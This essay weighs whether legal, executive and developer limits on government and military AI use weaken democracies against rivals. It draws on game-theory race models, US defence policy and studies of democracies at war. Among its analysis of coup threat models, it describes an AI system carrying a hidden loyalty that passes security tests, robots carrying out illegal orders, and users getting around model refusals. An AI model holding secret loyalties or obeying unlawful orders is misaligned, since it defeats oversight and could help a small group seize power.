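# Do Limits on Government and Military AI Use Handicap Democracies Against Autocracies?

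## The objection and the limits it concerns

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that only governments may lawfully do: fighting wars, spying, and policing with the power to arrest and punish. A limit is any rule, contract term or model behaviour that stops a government from using AI in some way it otherwise could. Limits include statutes, a defence ministry's orders to itself, and conditions that an AI company writes into a contract or trains into its model. People want limits to prevent accidents and civilian deaths and to protect privacy, among other reasons. The gravest reason is the fear that a president or a general could use AI to seize power or keep it permanently.

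The main strategic objection to such limits is that democracies will keep them and their rivals won't, leaving a country that restrains its own government weaker against China or Russia. Nearly every limit has some drawback, but the objection is that limits are a handicap, meaning a net loss of security against a rival even after counting substitutes for the lost capability and the limit's benefits.

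### Why people want limits

Rulers have always depended on other people. A dictator cannot shoot into a crowd, run the tax office and read everyone's letters alone, and the people who do these things for him can refuse, stall or leak. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that AI could end this dependence. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader needs only the machines, which engineers can build to obey him.

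South Korea's recent martial law crisis showed the value of the human check. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and troops went to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to vote the decree down. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to have the lawmakers dragged out, which Yoon denied. Nobody dragged them out, and martial law ended within hours. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, various commanders refused orders during the crisis and probably averted something much worse.

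This is only one case, and crowds who got in the soldiers' way and lawmakers who moved fast also helped that night. Still, it suits the argument because the man in charge was an elected president with lawful command of the troops, in a rich and settled democracy. A unit of armed drones that simply obeyed the commander-in-chief would have had no one to refuse as Kwak did.

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI in place of the many people whose cooperation a coup normally needs. Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that passes every security test and acts on that loyalty only after the army has deployed it. Or a handful of executives and officials could keep the best models to themselves and use them to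 plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone else could respond. None of these requires control of the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces didn't intervene.

In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a foreign power rises and the army buys robots to replace soldiers, under great pressure to field them quickly. The head of state insists that the robots obey his orders. The builders train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out an illegal order. In this scenario, the same foreign pressure that makes limits look like a handicap also leads the army to field unsafe systems.

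The full coup scenario requires AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published in April 2025: systems better than top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, plus robots that can do a soldier's physical work. Forethought thought this plausible within five to ten years. AI has advanced very fast since then, but no army can yet replace its infantry with robots. Forethought's milder worry concerns the slowness of large bureaucracies, which has protected people from their governments. AI could remove this friction, it argues, and make data processing so cheap that a government could prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale. That would take only software that can read and sort records, which already exists.

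### Who sets a limit, and where it bites

Limits on AI use differ in whom the AI would be used on and in who sets them. A domestic-use limit restricts how a government may use AI on its own people and institutions. A battlefield limit restricts how a military may use AI against an enemy. A developer limit is one the company making the AI sets, through its contracts or by training the model to refuse certain requests.

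| Who sets it | Domestic use | Battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature and courts | Agencies need a court order before wiretapping people inside the US for intelligence purposes | A Senate draft of 2026 would forbid AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon |
| The executive and its security services | A presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars AI from unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Senior Pentagon officials must review new autonomous weapons |
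| The AI developer | Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons |

The rows matter because different people can remove each kind of limit. Repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature, while a defence secretary can drop an internal rule with a signature. A government can escape a developer's limit by finding another supplier, or may be able to ignore it, since the company often can't see what its customer is doing. Forethought points out that government contracts often require the company to retain no data. Refusals that the company has trained into the model are different because they stay in place wherever the model is used.

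The columns matter because a rival army faces only what a democracy does on the battlefield. A ban on profiling citizens doesn't weaken a missile battery. But the two categories overlap. Security services hunt foreign spies and terrorists at home, so a clumsy surveillance ban could weaken them against a rival. A drone swarm that an army buys for the Taiwan Strait would also work just as well over its own capital. For this reason, some of the design rules that Forethought proposes are built into the weapon itself, such as geofencing (software that stops a weapon working outside a set area), a requirement that several people authorize its use, or a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command. These rules put domestic safeguards into battlefield hardware, so they would have to work without hindering commanders abroad.

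### What binds the US government today

The best-known US limit on battlefield AI is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, noted that this phrase was unchanged from the earlier version and called it the centrepiece of the US position in United Nations talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) observes that the phrase has never been clearly defined.

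The review procedure requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Two of them and a different third official must approve it again before troops receive it. The officials check that the weapon will break off its attack or ask an operator if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. They also check that testing covers realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A sensible buyer would demand most of this even if the procedure did not require it.

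The directive also has broad exceptions. Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment, not people. Such attacks are where a human is most obviously too slow to respond. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. On paper, then, the directive restricts rather little, though its text does not show how much delay the paperwork causes.

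The directive is also fragile because it is department policy, not law, and the Pentagon can rescind it at any time. It binds no other agency. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, or police and border forces. President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an update by early September 2026, so the 2023 text may already have been replaced. A week after that order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how Hegseth would address the risks if the revision reduced testing or human judgment. Gallego defended the limit on purely military grounds and did not mention coups.

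In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, with no further conditions from the company. Defense One (2026) explained that AI then has to meet only the legal standard that governs the department's use of force in general. Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. On its face, that authority could extend to Directive 3000.09.

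Trump's order of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), went further against developer limits. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. Forethought had singled out terms of service that the developer enforces technically as one of the few protections a leader could not remove alone, and the memorandum is an attempt to do so. The White House and Forethought both want several suppliers, the White House so that no single vendor can hold up the armed forces and Forethought as a protection against coups.

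The memorandum also replaced President Biden's order on the same subject, National Security Memorandum 25, and its guidance, which had banned agencies from some uses of AI outright. The new memorandum's only limit on surveillance is a ban on the "unauthorized or unlawful" kind, which adds little to existing law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service.

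Much therefore depends on what surveillance law forbids, and American law leaves a gap. It deals mainly with how the government collects information. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court to approve intelligence wiretaps inside the country. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from the phone company. But agencies can buy much the same information from commercial data brokers, which gather it from apps and advertising networks. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. Forethought still lists the loophole among the things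 to fix.

AI raises the value of that loophole. An agency can learn far more from the location trails of every phone in a city with a model that can read all of them than with a team of analysts. An any-lawful-use clause lets the agency use the model for this, because agencies may usually have a machine analyse data they can lawfully buy. A company might therefore want a surveillance limit stricter than the law.

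Congress has so far mostly asked for frameworks. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many meant to speed adoption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Its notable governance rules require a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess models. The congressional provision *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defense secretary to report any waiver of the directive, with the reasons, to the defense committees within 30 days.

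The draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 is more ambitious. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it in June 2026 and voted 18 to 9 to send it to the full Senate, Small Wars Journal reported. It would write the directive's review process into statute, require that operators can supervise a weapon and shut it down, and set up a register of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. On domestic use, Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, though the Arms Control Association found the surveillance language less specific than that of other Democratic proposals. The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that helps plan missions and choose targets.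 One defence analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

The committee draft is not binding, and it promotes military AI as well as limiting it. The senators who wanted human responsibility for the use of force also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and their draft would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon is already planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed it in the autumn and that, two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming it up.

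The European Union's AI Act is the most sweeping AI statute in any group of democracies, but it excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not limit European armies' use of AI on the battlefield. It does restrict the police, for instance in their use of live facial recognition in public places.

### The objection, premise by premise

The usual objection is that democracies restrict how their governments and militaries use AI, while autocracies do not. The objection shows that a particular limit is a handicap only if five claims are all true.

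1. The limit removes a useful capability. The evidence here is the record of what armies and security services do with AI, and whether a rule ever stopped them from doing something that worked. A review that catches a faulty weapon removes nothing worth having.
2. No substitute exists. Substitution means replacing the lost capability with another supplier, model or method. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the nearest thing to a test for developer limits. A statute is harder to get around, since it binds every supplier at once.
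3. Rivals accept no equivalent limit. Studies of how autocracies control their own AI bear on this, and so does the record of arms control. A rival might restrain itself for its own reasons, with no treaty, or might agree to a limit that each side could check.
4. The resulting gap affects security. Formal models of arms races can show when a small lag matters and when it does not, and history offers cases of states that gave up a weapon alone.
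5. Nothing the limit buys makes up for the loss. The possible gains include fewer accidents, more willing allies and engineers, and a government that its own security forces cannot overthrow. Surveys and experiments can measure some of this. The last item is the hardest to measure, because a coup that a limit prevented leaves no trace in the data.

If any one of the claims fails for a limit, that limit is not a handicap, even if it has other drawbacks. Different claims can fail for different limits, so a general verdict on "limits" is not very useful. For example, a ban on AI nuclear launch may remove nothing that a sane commander wants, while profiling citizens may be a real capability that a democracy can give up without affecting the balance with China.

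The objection is strongest if AI advantages compound. If AI speeds up AI research, a lag of a few months could grow into one that nobody can close, and then even a slight disadvantage today is intolerable. Forethought accepts that very rapid progress might give one country extreme dominance over all the others. But it also concludes that a coup in the leading country, currently the United States, could then give the plotters effective control of the whole world. Anyone who argues that the gap matters because advantages compound has to accept that compounding also makes a coup more harmful.

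### Who holds what

Hegseth argues, with little qualification, that military AI is a race, that "speed wins", and, in the words of the Department of War memorandum, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.) This last statement is a judgment about the fourth and fifth claims together, and the only evidence the memorandum gives for it is the pace of commercial AI.

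In his memorandum, Trump claims that competitors deploy military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", while earlier American administrations slowed their own side down with bureaucracy. He accepts the need for accountability, but locates it in an unbroken chain of command that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. The two sides disagree here because the coup argument is about the person at the top of that chain. A system that perfectly respects the chain of command protects against a rogue colonel, but not against a rogue president unless it puts the law first.

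The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a different argument that has little to do with China. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war. This is a strong argument against limits set by developers, but it does not count against limits set by statute, because Congress is elected. It is weakest where the law is out of date, as with purchased data, because "lawful" then includes practices that no legislature deliberately voted on.

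Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with Hegseth about the race but not about the limits. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that a coalition of democracies should secure a clear lead in AI over its autocratic rivals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He thinks no democracy should use it for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda. He thinks autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending a democracy, but wants strong safeguards around them. His position depends on being able to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones, which is easier with propaganda than with drones.

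Forethought, the strongest advocate of limits in this group, partly accepts the objection. In a footnote to its policy proposals, it admits that some of the rules may slow AI adoption and adds, "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition." It therefore favours safeguards that add real protection with little loss of capability. Logging every government use of AI would probably qualify, but requiring several people to approve each use of an autonomous weapon might not if they had to do so during a missile attack.

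## What formal models say about one-sided restraint

The objection assumes that a state does better without limits on its AI use, whatever its rival does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this is true. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, because game theory cannot measure the real gains and losses.

### A worked example

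Suppose a democracy and an autocratic rival each have a limit on their use of AI, and each must choose whether to keep or lift it. If only one state lifts its limit, it gains a military edge worth 4 points and the other side loses 4. If both lift their limits, the edges cancel. Each state that lifts its limit also suffers c points of harm at home, which represents wrongful arrests, abuses of power and the added chance of a coup.

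With c = 1, the payoffs are these, with the democracy's first in each cell:

| c = 1 | Rival keeps | Rival lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy keeps | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| Democracy lifts | 3, −4 | −1, −1 |

If the rival keeps its limit, the democracy gets 3 by lifting its own and 0 by keeping it. If the rival lifts, the democracy gets −1 by lifting and −4 by keeping. The democracy does better by lifting in both cases, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore lift and get −1, when both would have gotten 0 by keeping their limits. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but who would both be better off if both stayed silent. The objection is correct in this game, because a democracy that is alone in keeping its limit gets the worst result in the table.

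With c = 5, the same game looks different:

| c = 5 | Rival keeps | Rival lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy keeps | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| Democracy lifts | −1, −4 | −5, −5 |

Keeping the limit is now better in both columns. If the rival lifts its limit, the democracy still does badly, at −4, but lifting its own would do 5 points of harm at home to recover 4 abroad.

In both tables, lifting the limit changes a state's payoff by 4 − c, whatever the other side does. A state is therefore better off keeping its limit, even alone, when the domestic harm it avoids, c, is greater than the 4-point advantage it gives up. Substitutes lower that threshold: if another supplier or method recovers 3 of the 4 points, the state is better off keeping the limit whenever c is greater than 1.

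The value of c is largely a guess about a rare event. Suppose a coup would reduce the country's payoff by 100 points. If lifting the limit makes a coup one percentage point more likely, c is 1, and if it makes a coup five percentage points more likely, c is 5. The two tables could therefore describe the same country with estimates of coup risk only four percentage points apart, and nobody can estimate coup risk that precisely.

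Some formal versions of the objection leave out c. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that definition, a state that slows down for safety while its rival keeps racing must become less secure. The formula has no term for harm at home, so such harm cannot change this result.

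### When the rival's ruler gains from lifting

So far, domestic harm has counted against whoever decides. An autocrat may see it differently, since AI that finds dissidents helps to keep him in office. Suppose the rival's ruler gains 2 points from lifting a domestic-use limit, on top of any military edge, while the democracy would still suffer 5 points of harm:

| | Ruler keeps | Ruler lifts |
|---|---|---|
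| Democracy keeps | 0, 0 | −4, 6 |
| Democracy lifts | −1, −4 | −5, 2 |

The ruler lifts his limits in every case. He also gets more when both sides lift their limits (2) than when both keep them (0), so the democracy can't get him to keep his by offering to keep its own or threatening to lift them. Game theorists call this pattern Deadlock. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better if both keep their limits than if both lift them.

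The ruler's motives change only his own payoffs, so the democracy's best choice is the same as before. If he lifts his limit, the democracy still gets −4 by keeping its own and −5 by lifting it. China may well never accept a ban on mass surveillance, but that alone gives a democracy no reason to drop its own ban. An edge of 4 is also generous for a limit that has little effect on the battlefield. If the edge is zero, any domestic harm from lifting the limit justifies keeping it.

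Deadlock can turn into a dilemma if the reckless choice endangers the person making it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn only 1, but unsafe play also builds up a private risk for whoever chooses it. When the maximum risk is above about 13 percent, two safe players can expect to earn more over the whole race than two unsafe ones, although unsafe play remains tempting in every round. Similarly, an autocrat might come to want to limit AI that his own security chief could turn against him.

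Battlefield limits are easier to agree on when they prevent accidents that would hurt both sides. Suppose autonomous weapons with no human check give an edge of 4 and do no domestic harm, but each state that fields them adds 3 points of accident risk to both, for example from a mistaken strike that starts a war. If neither state fields them, each gets 0. A state that fields them alone gets 1 and leaves the other with −7. If both field them, each gets −6. Each state is still tempted to field them whatever the other does, because 1 beats 0 and −6 beats −7. But this time the autocrat also prefers mutual restraint, so the two could agree to a limit if each can check on the other. If the accident risk were above 4, each would keep the limit even if the other didn't. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test problems for language models, includes a similar scenario, in which a verifiable limit on autonomous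 weapons preserves rough military parity and makes accidental escalation less likely.

### The race to build

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an influential early model of a race to build AI, not of how AI is used. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a skill level between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a caution level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution level is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

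A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" (a number between 0 and 1) if another team wins safely. For a team with an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

A less skilled team can win by being more reckless, and the threat of this forces the leader to be less careful too. When all teams know each other's skill, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its caution is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity doubles its caution and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

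Danger therefore rises with enmity. It also rises when skill matters little compared with risk-taking, and usually when more teams join. If skill ranges from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 percent with five. Surprisingly, if the two teams know their own skill, or everybody's, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety margin.

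Later models mostly reach the opposite conclusion about information. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), later work found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously instead of choosing once, and finds that hiding capabilities until deployment makes a slower pace harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of competing firms, the technology moves further into dangerous territory when information arrives more slowly. The results probably differ because of timing. Learning that a rival is close can only frighten a team in a single round, but over many rounds the team can also see its rival slow down and respond by slowing down itself.

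Armstrong and colleagues' model is a poor guide to limits on use. It treats caution as time and effort spent before the AI exists, but a ban on profiling citizens diverts almost no effort from development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that a state which slows its AI development alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint needs international verification. That worry is reasonable for a pause in training, but it does not automatically apply to a rule about what the police may do with a finished model. The race model also ends when someone builds a working AI, so the outcome could count as a safe win, worth the full 1 point, even if a president then used the AI to abolish elections.

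Not every race is a prisoner's dilemma, however. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma: each side would rather hold back if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race. RAND, an American research institute, has published both views, in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* and Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). Root found that adding shared risks such as misuse to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

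Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out where one kind of game turns into another. Two states each race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if a racer wins, or pause. Take two equally capable states, a prize that goes wholly to the winner, and moderate uncertainty about who would win. Their formulas then give these results:

- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 0.8 times what a safe win is worth, both race.
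- Between about 0.8 and 2.2 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- Above about 2.2 times, each pauses even if the other races.

In a version where one state has a lead, it has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. The leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to race. This is the outcome critics of limits fear, but the leader would do worse by racing too. The result depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be, which nobody knows. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

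The trust dilemma also exposes a weakness in the worked example, which assumed that the gain from getting ahead equals the loss from falling behind. Suppose instead that the gain is 2, the loss is 6, and c is 4. The democracy should then keep its limit if the rival does (0 against −2) but lift it if the rival lifts (−4 against −6), so it should also lift against a ruler who always does. These payoffs could plausibly describe a battlefield limit in a close contest, where an army that falls behind loses the war, but they are much less plausible for most limits on domestic use.

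### Showing restraint to a rival that might strike first

A limit can also change what a rival fears. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a future in which the United States is about to acquire AI that would let it impose its will on every other country indefinitely. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed in it might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince such a rival that the US would not use this power to destroy it.

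A promise costs nothing, so a rival has little reason to believe one. Patell and Guest therefore look at four ways of attaching a cost, taken from earlier research on international relations:

| Signal | When the United States pays | Example | Could it restrain an aggressive government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Only if the penalty at least matches the gain from domination |
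| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on a show of good faith | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Years of upkeep on such a project | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips housed in a country that could seize them | Only if the stake at least matches the gain from domination |

Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive government would accept them too. It has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, since it plans to dominate everyone later. Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they leave a government worse off if it breaks its word. If the penalty is large enough, even an aggressive government keeps its word, and the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces.

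A more drastic approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to remove the option. The United States could build only models that lack the skills to design overwhelming weapons, or that refuse to help design them. It could also build weapons that physically cannot fire first. A rival that was sure of these limits would be completely reassured, but it is hard to see how a rival could verify them. Users regularly get around models' refusals, a hidden data centre could hold an unrestricted model, and a restricted model might help to build an unrestricted successor. Proving that the limits are real could also expose secrets.

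All of these schemes share two problems. First, power may shift, so a penalty that looks crushing today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Second, intentions may change, because a peaceful government can lose an election or stop being peaceful once it is able to dominate others.

Patell and Guest express the second problem as a condition. The rival refrains from starting a preventive war only if it thinks the chance that America will crush it is no greater than its loss from the war divided by its loss from being crushed. If it would lose 10 points from the war and 100 from being crushed, it waits as long as it puts that chance at 10 percent or less.

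Visible restraint lowers a rival's incentive to strike when it brings the rival's estimate of the danger below the threshold for attacking, even if the rival doesn't fully trust America. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that America would get it first, and a 60 percent chance that America would then use it to crush others. The product is 15 percent, and the rival attacks. If restraint lowers only the last figure to 30 percent, the product falls to 7.5 percent and the rival waits. A rival already certain that America would gain that advantage would need far more reassurance.

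Several of the measures Patell and Guest suggest are ordinary limits on the American government: a larger role for Congress before a first strike, closer oversight of secret weapons programmes, and respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the documents that set how AI models should behave. Limits against a coup should also help, because a coup in Washington could change American intentions in a way that would greatly alarm Beijing. But this is all theory, and Patell and Guest offer no case of AI limits reassuring a rival. They also warn that some signals could backfire. For instance, revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons might make rivals suspect a secret breakthrough and speed up the race.

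### Races to remove rules

In the first table, both states lifted their limits and both ended up worse off. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks something similar is happening to AI safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) describes American politicians and companies who cite China as a reason to oppose regulation, and a Chinese government that dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should win the race first and deal with safety afterwards. That belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow development down, and if winning adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

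On the first point, Abiri cites a public ranking in which users vote on chatbots' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power. Popularity with chatbot users is a weak measure of military strength, and the figures are old. Abiri also concedes that a one-year lead could justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits.

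The evidence that rules needn't slow anyone down is mixed. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent by letting firms test new products under supervision. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after reforms set review deadlines and paid for more reviewers. Both cases show that a good procedure is faster than a bad one, but neither shows that adding a procedure saves time where there was none. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive, as the Dodd-Frank banking law was.

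Abiri argues that fast, unregulated development gives rivals tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This argument is about rules for companies that build AI, so it applies only partly to limits on governments. The point that leads are short applies best. If a rival can copy a capability within months, the 4 points gained by lifting a limit soon fade, but the surveillance system the government built at home remains. Abiri calls this trade "permanent risks for temporary benefits". Battlefield experience is harder to copy than software, though, so an army that lifts a limit early might keep some of its edge for longer.

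### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume the size of the edge. Someone has to choose the values, such as an edge worth 4 points or a catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good, and the conclusion follows from that choice. A general who sets the edge at 10 and a civil liberties lawyer who sets it at 1 can both use the first table correctly and still disagree completely. Only evidence about how much particular limits handicap a country in practice can settle their disagreement.

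Most of the models also treat a state as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the games inside each country, such as an American party's struggle to keep the presidency. The omission is serious for limits on domestic use. A president who would gain 2 points from spying on opponents has the same incentive as the autocrat in the third table to lift the limit, even when the country loses 5. The rule about domestic harm and military edge therefore works only if someone other than the president applies it, which is a reason to put such limits in statutes instead of presidential memoranda.

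Two states can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly and expect the game to continue. Suppose the two states in the first table do this, and each keeps its limit until the other cheats, after which both lift their limits for good. A state that cheats gains 3 points once and then gets 1 point less in every later round, so it gains nothing on average if the chance of another round is always at least 75 percent. A decisive lead would destroy this arrangement, because no one could later punish the winner. As Patell and Guest point out, such a state might stop caring about its reputation. If both sides expect the next breakthrough to be decisive, each has reason to cheat just before it arrives, however well they have cooperated until then.

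## The historical record of constrained states and one-sided bans

Doubts about whether a constrained state can win wars are much older than AI. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought democracies "decidedly inferior" to other governments in running foreign affairs. John F. Kennedy believed they were at a disadvantage against systems built mainly for war. Since the early 1990s, political scientists have checked these fears against the record of the past two centuries. They compare whole systems of government, so they test the objection only in its broadest form. Studies of restraint in particular wars, and of weapons or powers that only one side gave up, are closer to the case of AI.

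### Democracies at war

Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found that democracies have won more than three quarters of the wars they have fought since 1815. Their statistical tests use 197 entries, each covering one country's part in a war or a phase of a war. Minkwitz (2005), in *Demokratien und militärische Effektivität*, a German review of the debate, reports Reiter and Stam's win rates for democracies as 93 percent when they attacked and 63 percent when they were attacked.

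Reiter and Stam offer two explanations for democracies' success in war. One is that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters may remove them for losing. *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter, 2010) argues that these leaders also get better advice, since the press is free and officers can tell them unwelcome truths without risking punishment. The other explanation is that societies which value the individual produce soldiers with more initiative and better leaders. Reiter and Stam tested and rejected the ideas that democracies win because they are richer or because they come to each other's aid.

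If democracies win more often because they choose their wars carefully, limits on their leaders are a military asset. Reiter and Stam even argue that when democratic leaders act covertly, and so don't need public consent, their countries behave more like other states and get into doomed ventures. But careful choice helps a democracy less when its enemy starts the war. Beijing would probably decide when to start a war over Taiwan, so the 63 percent win rate for democracies that were attacked is the more relevant figure.

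Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, attacked the way the wars were counted. The data credit Britain and the United States with beating Nazi Germany, although roughly 85 percent of the German army was fighting on the eastern front for most of the war. In other wars the democracy was simply much stronger than its enemy. Israel gets victories for its 1969–70 war with Egypt and its 1982 war in Lebanon, which most analysts call draws. Desch went through 75 wars and kept only 21 as fair tests of whether democracy helps. His counts, leaving out draws, are these:

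| Wars counted | Wins for the democratic side |
|---|---|
| All wars involving a clear democracy | 23 of 28 (82%) |
| All wars between a more and a less democratic side | 36 of 51 (71%) |
| Fair tests involving a clear democracy | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Fair tests between a more and a less democratic side | 12 of 21 (57%) |

When Desch reran the simplest statistical test on the fair fights alone, democracy no longer had a significant effect. Reiter and Stam replied in *Democracy and Victory*, the exchange published with Desch (2003), that cutting so many cases had skewed the results. They have a point, because the estimated effect of democracy hardly changed, from 0.0359 to 0.0364, while the margin of error more than doubled as the number of observations fell from 197 to 34. There are too few fair fights to show whether democracy's advantage disappears in them.

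Other parts of the critique are harder to answer. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56 percent of the entries for the most democratic countries and 75 percent of those countries' wins, so anything else peculiar to these three could explain the pattern. Desch suggests that rich, geographically safe countries with strong allies are likely both to become democracies and to win wars. Britain won 81 percent of its wars after 1648, a period that began long before it was democratic, while France, which was more exposed, won 58 percent. Many harsh autocracies also won their wars. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that military strength, wealth and democracy each make victory more likely, with strength mattering most and democracy least.

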